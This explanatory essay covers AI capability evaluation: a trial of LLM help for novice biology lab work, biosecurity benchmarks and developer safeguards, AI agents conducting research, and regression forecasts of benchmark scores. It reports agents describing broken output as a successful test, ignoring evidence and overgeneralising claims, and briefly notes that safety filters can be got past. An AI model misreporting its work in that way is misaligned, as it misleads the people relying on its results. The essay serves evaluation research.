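### 153 novices and five tasks

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups.

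Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. The researchers supplied a laboratory and told them what to achieve, but not how. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (cloning) and producing a low-risk virus. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three.

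| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Cloning (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

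None of the differences is statistically significant. Cell culture comes closest, with a p-value of 0.059. The p-value falls to 0.025 among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but with several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one result like that could easily be due to chance.

The results surprised most people who tried to predict them. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results were known. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, so knowing the subject well didn't help them judge how novices would do.

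The trial's main measure, passing all three core tasks, is closer to passing three stage tests than to completing the whole task. The people who passed did the tasks separately, and the researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so nobody had to rely on DNA they had cloned themselves. The trial also left out getting the materials and setting up a laboratory.

### Nine finishers where the product rule predicts two or three

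*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, applies the product rule to the three core tasks. Multiplying the rates in the table predicts that 1.2% of people would finish all three without AI and 2.0% with it, or two or three people in total, but nine people did.

Part of the gap comes from the order of the tasks. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so multiplying the two rates counts the cell culture failures twice. Leaving out the cell culture rate raises the prediction to about four people.

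Differences between people probably explain the rest of the gap. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, the chance of nine or more people managing both would have been less than 1%. Poor attendance explains little of this. All nine finishers were among the 128 people who came to nearly every session, and the predicted number for that group is still only between four and five. Hong and colleagues also found that a statistical model predicted results much better when it allowed some people to be more skilled than others across all the tasks.

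### Could small gains have multiplied?

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, because so few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The most likely effect is a modest gain, but the data are also consistent with no gain or a small loss.

A modest gain on each part can become a large gain on the whole. If AI raised the success rate on three independent tasks by a factor of 1.42 each, it would raise the rate of completing all three by

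$$1.42^3\approx 2.9.$$

Multiplying the actual ratios for the three core tasks gives a smaller gain of about 1.6, because the AI group did slightly worse at cloning.

However, gains multiply fully only if the tasks are independent, and in this trial the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. In the extreme case, if everyone who passed the hardest task also passed the other two, the gain on the whole would equal the gain on the hardest task, 1.42. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which provides no evidence that the gains multiplied.

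The number of finishers can't settle the matter. The observed ratio of 0.79 has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (the upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence). The interval just excludes a 2.9-fold gain but easily includes a 1.6-fold gain or a large loss. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Detecting a 1.6-fold gain 80% of the time would take roughly 600 people in each group.

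The researchers also measured partial progress, which gives more data, and the AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked within the tasks. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who reaches a late step also counts as having passed the earlier ones, so a few successful people can raise the score on many steps. The AI group did worse on the last step of cloning, which is the only step that counts as completing that task.

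The trial also can't show whether models with higher written scores help people more, because everyone in the AI group had access to the same models. Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year to check what the written tests predict. Developers would still need the written tests between trials, since they often have only days or weeks to test a model before release. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running.

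### Physical skill, time and persistence

Written tests don't measure whether a person can carry out the advice. Participants in both groups named YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. But physical skill wasn't the only obstacle. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard for novices because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye.

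In cloning, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. The researchers had chosen these models partly for their high scores on a written test of cloning, so participants' poor manual skills can't fully explain this failure.

Using a model well is another skill. Models can help interpret photographs of an experiment, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. People who used AI more did not do detectably better at cell culture. Experts who know what information matters write the questions on a written test, but a novice using a model may not know what to ask next or notice a wrong answer.

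Time also limited how many people could finish. The trial lasted about 53 days, and the median time to succeed at cell culture was 45 days in the internet group and 31 days in the AI group. That left a typical person about one week for virus production in the internet group and about three weeks in the AI group. In a longer trial, the AI group's head start might have led to more finishers, or the internet group might have caught up.

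Persistence matters because most attempts fail. Even participants who learned to measure small volumes accurately needed a median of eight attempts without AI and five with it. Participants were paid by the hour and could earn a bonus for completing the study, but 25 of the 153 still dropped out or missed too many sessions. A written test scores individual answers, so it can't show whether someone would keep going after a month of failed experiments.

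### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

Part tests can still be useful for safety decisions, because a single failure can rule out success on the whole task. If the task requires a certain skill and a person using AI lacks it, they can't do the task. But passing every test doesn't show that they can do it, because the task may also require skills that nobody thought to test.

A pass is weaker evidence that a model can help with the whole task when more of the models that can't help would also pass. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that a model can give a novice enough help to complete a dangerous task. The table uses invented pass rates to show how a test result should change that estimate.

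| Test | Pass rate if the model can help enough | Pass rate if it can't | Chance it can, after a pass | Chance it can, after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 100% | 5% | 69% | 0% |
| Easy test | 100% | 80% | 12% | 0% |
| Easy test that capable models sometimes fail | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |

Passing the hard test is strong evidence, though not proof, while passing the easy one is almost no evidence. Written biology tests have become more like the easy one as models have improved. Righetti says that developers could once cite models' below-expert scores as a reason to think the risk was low. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, so developers can no longer make that argument, but the high scores don't prove that a novice with a model could do the work.

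The last row shows that failing a test of one part rules out success on the whole task only if a capable model would reliably pass that test. The whole task must also require the tested skill. Several models did badly on questions about metal complexes and still found the best complex, so they evidently didn't need the knowledge in those questions. In a laboratory, a person might also get round a missing skill by asking a colleague or buying a finished material.

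The trial is similarly limited as a way of ruling out risk. It suggests that mid-2025 models didn't help the average novice much over eight weeks. Trained biologists, or novices with more time and newer models, might get much more out of AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### How a developer uses part tests

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports many biology tests, including knowledge questions, virology questions with images, LAB-Bench, longer virology tasks, short computational tasks, and trials of how much the models help people plan. Based on the results, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon, so it released the model with the stronger protections it calls ASL-3.

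Anthropic treated the lack of a clear failure as enough reason for precautions, and did not have to show that anybody could complete the whole task with the model's help. This makes sense if unnecessary safeguards, which can block legitimate biology questions, do much less harm than a missed danger.

In the July 2026 safety report for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic reached the second conclusion despite strong benchmark scores, because the model got stuck repeatedly checking its own work on open-ended problems. Designing a new weapon would require solving such problems, so failing at them can outweigh passing many narrower tests. But the failure is reassuring only as long as better software or a human partner can't get the model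 unstuck.

Readers also need enough detail to judge whether a failed test was fair. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports against a list of 23 things they should disclose. For one LAB-Bench test of laboratory protocols, OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 requirements that applied.

### Failing because of the tools

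A model may have the biological knowledge a test requires and still fail because it can't use the software. *Same Biology, Different Scores* (2026) tests this with DISSECT, a set of nine computer-based biosecurity tasks. Some tasks come in matched pairs with the same scientific content, but only one task in each pair requires the model to write and run code.

Some models that got nearly everything right in the version without code got almost nothing right in the version with code. The ranking of the models also sometimes changed between versions, including which model came first. These results are preliminary because they come from only two pairs of tasks, but a lack of biological knowledge can't easily explain such a large drop when the biology was the same in both versions.

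Tools can also make a model worse at things it could otherwise do. DISSECT found this on some tasks that depended mostly on reasoning. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 answered 656 biomedical research questions with and without tools. It scored at least as well without them on every type of requirement, including citing real evidence (19.3 without tools, 17.1 with them). This result comes from one model, and a better search tool might reverse it.

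Sometimes the model doesn't attempt the task. DISSECT found that some models refused a question when they had access to tools but answered the same question without them. A multiple-choice benchmark would count the refusal as a wrong answer. Wintermute (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, found that refusals usually came from the provider's filters, before the model had begun to reason about the task. A low score may therefore reflect the filter more than the model, and it is no reassurance if somebody gets past the filter. The laboratory trial and SecureBio's April tests avoided this problem by having the filters switched off.

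Whether a coding failure should count depends on who will do the work. An agent working alone has to run its own code, so a model that can't will fail however much biology it knows. But a person who can program needs only the model's knowledge, so the version of the test without code better indicates how much the model could help them.

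## Research in which the engineering succeeds and the result is rejected

In DISSECT, some models had the biological knowledge but couldn't write the code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem in two machine-learning projects. The agents did all the programming and ran their experiments without help, but expert reviewers rejected both of the resulting papers.

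### Two questions with no published answer

The researchers took each question from a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on the question without seeing the paper. One of the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The first question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits, and measure and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it works from. The agent had to design a way to detect these drops without the right answers for the new data, and explain why the method depends on TabPFN's design.

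Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, an agent framework that accepts models from different companies. Each agent had six days, rented graphics processors, access to the open web, and $3,000 to spend on model use. The researchers stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the framework, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a clearer rewrite of the papers.

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected an agent to get stuck on errors.

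### Why the authors rejected the papers

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, gave it 2 out of 6. The agent seemed to have picked its five main traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", by hand. It trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting such words, so a high score might only mean that the model had learned those words. The paper also reported that changing the weights worked no better, in a fair comparison, than an existing way of steering the model while it runs.

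Viet Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. The agent had tested several signals from inside the model, found none useful, and concluded that no such signal could help. Nguyen knew from earlier work that the tested signals don't help, so the experiments were probably right, but the agent was wrong to generalise from a few failed signals to all possible ones. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm, which Nguyen thought was either a published method or part of another one.

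Both agents narrowed their search early. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried and dropped six approaches in the first 14 hours, then didn't look for a new one in the more than 100 hours it had left. Both finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

### Failures with no line on the checklist

The table compares some of the failures with the closest items that a benchmark designer might have put on a checklist of engineering steps for these projects.

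| What went wrong | Nearest line on the checklist | Would the line catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit | Follow the format rules | Yes |
| One agent never used its paid outside review | Use the review tools provided | Yes |
| The agent picked the traits by hand | Train a model for each trait | No |
| Its measure of each trait was partly circular | Measure each trait | No |
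| A few failed signals became a claim about all signals | Test each signal and report the result | No |
| The agent stopped looking for new approaches on the first day | None | No |
| Both agents answered bad reviews by adding caveats | Get reviews and revise the paper | No |

The two failures that the list would catch are the least important. A designer who had read the reviews could add lines for the others, such as "choose the traits on a stated principle", but writing those lines in advance is much harder. AstaBench's instructions fix most of the experiment, so its checklist writers know which baseline and tests to require. Here the agent chose the experiment, and a different experiment would have needed a different list.

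A general criterion, such as "the experiments support the conclusion", would apply to any experiment, but scoring it would be nearly as hard as judging the whole paper.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a report by Dhruv Trehan and colleagues, gives a smaller example. Their system, built from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, pursued four research ideas, three of which failed. In one case, the system went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks. A checklist could have credited it for building a baseline, running the comparison and reporting the outcome, although the comparison was meaningless. The system also described obviously broken output as a successful test.

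The fourth idea was to detect attempts to trick a model into harmful answers by measuring how much its answers vary. This also failed, but the system found out why. A well-trained model refuses in almost the same words every time, and the method treats consistent answers as a sign that nothing is wrong. A conference for papers written mainly by AI accepted this negative result as a borderline case. Trehan and colleagues had chosen the idea and toned down the paper's claims, so some of the judgement was theirs.

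### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. Africa said in a side comment that the agent had missed the point of the original paper, which is a hard standard to meet because the agent hadn't seen that paper. Some of the researchers who ran the study are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. But they published the reviews, and the specific flaws the reviews describe don't depend on the reviewers' preferences.

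The instructions may have caused part of the failure. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a sweeping negative claim.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier failures. This agent found a real dataset with shifted data, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial shifts. But its experiments were again too small, and it made no new contribution. It spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. The researchers don't report a review score for this run, so the evidence that it failed is weaker than for the first two.

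### Subtask scores and ignored evidence

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents reason on a much larger set of tasks. They ran three models more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In some domains, such as molecular simulation, the agent mostly has to carry out a known procedure. In others, such as identifying the ions in a solution, it has to form hypotheses and design tests to tell them apart.

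Experts also split the tasks into subtasks, and for each subtask the agent receives the output of the earlier steps. The table shows average scores with ReAct, software in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions. "Parts" means the subtasks and "whole" means the complete task.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5, parts | Claude Sonnet 4.5, whole | GPT-OSS 120B, parts | GPT-OSS 120B, whole | GPT-4o, parts | GPT-4o, whole |
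|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular structure from spectra, easier version | 52% | 42% | 48% | 4% | 38% | 2% |
| Ions in a solution, hardest version | 64% | 28% | 25% | 2% | 24% | 0% |
| Hidden electrical circuit | 100% | 73% | 53% | 20% | 26% | 0% |
| Machine-learning pipeline | 93% | 73% | 55% | 0% | 40% | 73% |

On the spectra, GPT-OSS scored only four points below Claude on the parts, but Claude scored about ten times as high on the whole task. On the machine-learning pipeline, GPT-OSS scored higher than GPT-4o on the parts, but GPT-4o did far better on the whole task.

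Claude's perfect score on the circuit subtasks would guarantee success on the whole task if completing the subtasks were enough and Claude did them equally well separately and as part of the whole task. At least one of these conditions must be false. On the pipeline task, GPT-4o scored higher on the whole than it did on average on the subtasks, which couldn't happen if the whole required every subtask and both scores came from the same runs. Some subtasks may therefore be unnecessary.

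Ríos-García and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief in a sample of runs. In 68% of these runs, the agent gathered a result but did not use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and in 71% it never changed a belief. The agent changed a belief because of contradicting evidence in only 26% of runs, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7%. Human experts checked 25 of the runs and agreed with Claude's labels about as well as with each other.

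These are shares of runs, so they don't show how much evidence an agent ignored in each one. Agents ignored evidence more often on procedural tasks (82%) than on hypothesis-driven ones (60%), although they generally scored higher on the procedural tasks. Ignoring a result may do little harm when the next step is already known, but it matters more when the result should determine that step.

The researchers also tried giving agents the first steps of an earlier successful run. On procedural tasks such as the machine-learning pipeline, one or two correct steps were enough to raise the success rate. On the tasks involving spectra, ions and planning chemical syntheses, agents improved only when given almost the entire solution. So on the tasks that most resemble open research, getting the early parts right did little to help with the later ones.

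In a statistical model, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the agent software for 1.5%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software won't fix the reasoning. But they compared only two fairly similar kinds of software, and the choice made a large difference in some cases despite its small average effect. On the machine-learning pipeline, GPT-OSS scored 0% with ReAct, one of the two kinds, and 80% with the other. All three models are from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may be out of date.

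### Rediscovering published findings

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) tested whether agents could rediscover findings from 30 papers on how language models behave. The agents received the question, the data and the measure of success, but had to design the experiment themselves. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end.

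A language model compared each agent's claims with the paper's, and the F1 score penalizes both missed findings and unsupported claims. Among four agents from August 2025, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 46.7 out of 100, and the other three scored between 31.9 and 41.9. Scores often varied widely between runs on the same question.

Wang and colleagues traced each wrong or missing claim to the stage where the error began. Most errors began in planning the research or drawing conclusions, and fewer in writing and running the code. This fits what happened to Opus 4.8 a year later, but the sorting method favours labelling errors as planning errors. Departing from the published method counts as a planning error, and the AI that proposed the labels was told to look for planning errors before analysis errors. On some neural-network questions that needed more computing, most failures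 came from the code and its execution.

One question was whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for some racial groups. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the patients' notes, then added back a single label and compared the predictions. According to Wang and colleagues, all four agents skipped the first step, so other clues to race stayed in the notes. Two of the agents scored zero.

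But an example in the paper's appendix doesn't fit this account. An agent reports that it removed all the racial cues, varied only the label and found no significant differences. It could use only 182 of 500 replies, so it may have missed a real effect. But even if the experiment had been perfect, this conclusion would have lost points for contradicting the paper. Comparing conclusions with a published answer checks the whole result, but it can't distinguish a bad study from a good one that happened to come out differently.

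### When a computer can check the whole

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can produce complete research results without anyone scoring the parts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

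If Lean accepts a proof, it doesn't matter how the model planned its work or how many dead ends it followed. Because checking is easy, it is also practical to try many problems and keep only the successes. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI published about one group of results for every eleven problems, but this isn't a success rate, because it published only the results it considered significant.

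Errors are harder to rule out in the manuscripts without Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after the release because of a sign error in one, and it revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Later that month, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It is keeping the proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it. They want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

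Even a Lean proof leaves something for people to check, because it establishes only the statement written in the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even if the code proves the result another way, it doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

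If a whole proof can be checked easily, a list of its parts isn't needed to decide whether the statement has a proof. But the check doesn't show whether the statement was worth proving or whether anyone can learn from the proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. But the model may have shown some judgement about what to prove. Several mathematicians suspect that it came up with some of the questions itself, because they are so specialised or go against what experts believed.

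Part of the TabPFN project could have had a check like this. Researchers could test each alarm on hidden datasets with known drops in accuracy and compare its results with those of existing alarms. An expert would still need to judge the explanation of why the alarm works. The personality project is harder to check because part of the task was to decide which traits were worth measuring.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents have already beaten human experts on machine-learning tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model faster. As in the fly study, agents seem to do better when they can measure their progress. The mathematical results are weaker evidence for this, because they come from a different model as well as a different subject.

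### Can judgement be a part score?

If judgement is the missing part, a benchmark could try to score it separately. The agents in the two rejected projects had their own reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews raised many of the human reviewers' main objections, such as that the failure of six hand-designed statistics didn't show that nothing could work.

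The AI reviewer's verdicts don't establish that it has good judgement, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. It was also milder than the human reviewers and usually chose "weak reject". A proper test would mix strong and weak papers and measure how well the reviewer separates them.

Even a reviewer that passed this test might not help. Both agents responded to the criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues think one reason is that the reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, so the agents gave them similar weight. Finding a flaw, recognising that it is fatal and changing course are separate skills, and a high score on finding flaws wouldn't have predicted success here.

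Ríos-García and colleagues instead wrote 20 to 25 reasoning questions for each domain. They estimated reasoning ability from these questions, so the 41.4% figure suggests that short tests can measure something important. But with only three models, it is hard to separate reasoning from everything else that makes one model better than another. In the abstract, they attribute the same 41.4% to the "base model" as a whole.

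Human experts don't always agree on what good judgement is either. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Such disagreement matters less for papers as weak as these two, but it limits how precisely anyone could score judgement on better work.

A stage test could at least measure the decision to change course. An agent would receive a record showing six failed approaches, a bad review and 100 hours left, and would choose what to do next. Several researchers would independently judge the same cases, and the benchmark would use only those where most of them agreed. Those would probably be the easiest cases, so an agent could pass the test and still choose badly when experts are unsure.

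## Predicting whole-task results by regression

Ríos-García and colleagues used a regression to link scores on short reasoning questions to success on whole tasks. A regression fits a formula to the results of systems tested on both, which can then predict a new system's success on whole tasks from its scores on the questions. This can work even if the questions aren't parts of the task. For example, people's ratings of chatbot answers help predict how many software bugs a model can fix, because more capable models tend to do better at both. The prediction relies on this correlation, so it can fail for a new system or task that doesn't follow it.

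### Tests for jobs that few people do

Employers faced this problem long before AI. To find out whether a test predicts job performance, a company compares workers' test scores with their performance, but many jobs have too few workers for a reliable comparison. In 1952, the industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a method for small businesses that he called synthetic validity. Researchers break jobs into components, such as handling stress or working in a team, and pool data on workers from many jobs that share a component. They estimate how well each test predicts each component, then combine the estimates for the components of the job they care about.

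Suppose job performance is a weighted sum of components, all measured on the same standard scale. If a test correlates at $r_j$ with component $j$, its correlation with the whole job is

$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_j r_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j\sum_k w_j w_k r_{jk}}},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of component $j$ and $r_{jk}$ is the correlation between components $j$ and $k$. Take a job with three equally weighted components that correlate at 0.4 with each other, and a test that correlates at 0.20 with each of them. The test's correlation with the whole job is then $0.6/\sqrt{5.4}$, or 0.26.

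The formula is exact if performance on the whole task is the sum of performance on the components, which means that good work on one component can make up for bad work on another. That may be roughly true of a hotel manager's work, but it isn't true of a research pipeline in which one failed stage ruins the result.

Nei (2015), in *Synthetic Validity*, summarises two comparisons of synthetic validity with conventional studies of whole jobs. Jeff Johnson tried both methods on the same large groups of workers and found their estimates equally accurate. Brent Holland and Dawn Lambert reanalysed 40 earlier studies and also found the synthetic estimates accurate. Nei gives no figures for how close the two methods came, and the summary was published by Hogan, a company that sells personality tests. Harvey (2015), in *Motor Oil or Snake Oil*, a more sceptical reply to an earlier article by Johnson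 and colleagues, wrote that synthetic validity is a tool and not a panacea.

Johnson could check the method because he had large groups, but its main use is for jobs where nobody can run the conventional study, such as Air Force intelligence analyst or arson investigator on a bomb squad. AI researchers face the same difficulty because they can check a prediction only on tasks that some models already complete.

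Even a close match wouldn't show that the researchers had divided the job correctly. In the example above, tripling the weight of one component changes the result only from 0.26 to 0.25, because the test predicts every component equally well. If one general ability helps with everything, almost any list of components will produce a close match.

The correlations in hiring are also modest. In Hogan's archive, personality scales had correlations of 0.21 to 0.29 with six kinds of safety-related behaviour, after correcting for unreliable ratings. A scale with a correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variance in the behaviour. Such a scale can improve hiring on average, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular person can do the job.

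### From many benchmarks to a few factors

For AI systems, researchers start with a table of benchmark scores and look for a few factors, which are combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. They then predict an agent's success rate from its factor scores $F_1,\dots,F_k$:

$$\hat s=\sigma(\beta_0+\beta_1F_1+\dots+\beta_kF_k),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

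The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps the prediction between 0% and 100%. Researchers estimate the $\beta$ values from agents whose success rates they already know.

Suppose $\beta_0$ is −2, general ability has a coefficient of 1.5 and skill with tools has a coefficient of 0.5. An agent that scores 1 on both factors has a predicted success rate of 50%. If its tool score drops to −1, the prediction falls to 27%. But an agent that scores 3 on general ability and −3 on tool skill has a predicted success rate of 73%, even if it can barely use the software the task requires.

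Regressions of this type are called compensatory, because strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses a compensatory formula that sums four factors. The researchers also tried a version that multiplies a separate curve for each skill, much like the product rule, but the fit did not converge. A version between the two made worse predictions than the sum. This is some evidence for the sum, but only 6% of the score table is filled in, so there may be too little data to fit anything else.

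Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a single factor. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, or at Google DeepMind. They model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with ability. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The same method produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different scale.

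They then used ability to predict METR's time horizons, which come from whole tasks. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%. The fitted horizon in minutes is $\exp(3.69\,C_m-4.58)$, where $C_m$ is the model's estimated ability. This gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, with an ability of 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, with 2.65. The method doesn't require knowing which skills the METR tasks need or how those skills combine.

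### Forecasts for January 2026

A regression can also forecast the scores of models that don't exist yet. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted how well agents would do on three benchmarks a year later. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software bugs to fix, and Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning engineering problems, on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

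The forecast has two steps. For the best models at each date $t$, a straight line predicts the Elo rating $z$, which comes from people choosing between two models' answers in a chat. An S-curve then turns the rating into a benchmark score $y$:

$$z=ct+d,\qquad y=\sigma(ez+f).$$

Pimpale and colleagues first tested six methods on 38 older models, fitting each method to earlier releases and testing it on later ones. The method that used chat ratings had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the release date. A version that replaced chat ratings with a common factor computed from benchmark scores did slightly better (8.2), but too few of the newest models had the required benchmark scores. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for a year ahead would be.

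They made separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best agent anyone would build. The table compares these forecasts with the actual results and with the median forecast from a survey of 421 people at around the same time. The survey and most of the results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Regression forecast | Survey median | Result |
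|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | 54% | – | 76.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, best agent | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The result in the first row is for Claude Opus 4.5, which was out by the end of 2025, and comes from *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026). According to SWE-bench, the agent in that test had only a command line. Pimpale and colleagues gave their agent more than that, so a difference in tools can't easily explain why the forecast was 23 points too low. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems.

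The regression did about as well as the survey on the best agents for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and much worse on RE-Bench. Its forecasts of when scores would pass 90% on SWE-bench Verified were also mixed. It forecast March 2026 for the best agents, and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Mythos, a model from spring 2026, at 93.9%. It forecast January 2028 for simple agents, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) already listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a simple agent on 1 September 2026, at least 16 months before the forecast date.

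Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. They fitted the curves almost entirely to models from before reasoning models, which spend much more computing on each answer, became common. If reasoning helps an agent fix bugs more than it helps a chatbot please its users, the old curve will underestimate bug-fixing scores from chat ratings. This probably explains much of the error for simple agents, though nobody has tested it.

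Even a perfect forecast would predict only performance on the benchmark. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench problems are unusually clean and give quick feedback, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines, so a score above the experts' doesn't mean that AI can automate research.

### What the common factor misses

A single factor works as well as it does because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs in different categories, such as maths and coding. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task, which raises the correlations.

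The factor accounts for only about half the variation in scores, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. A second, much weaker factor separates models that are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and maths from models with the opposite profile. It is called "Claudiness" because most of the first kind are Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in newer Claude models, although the gap in maths may be closing. Two models with the same general score can therefore have quite different chances of success on a task that is mostly programming.

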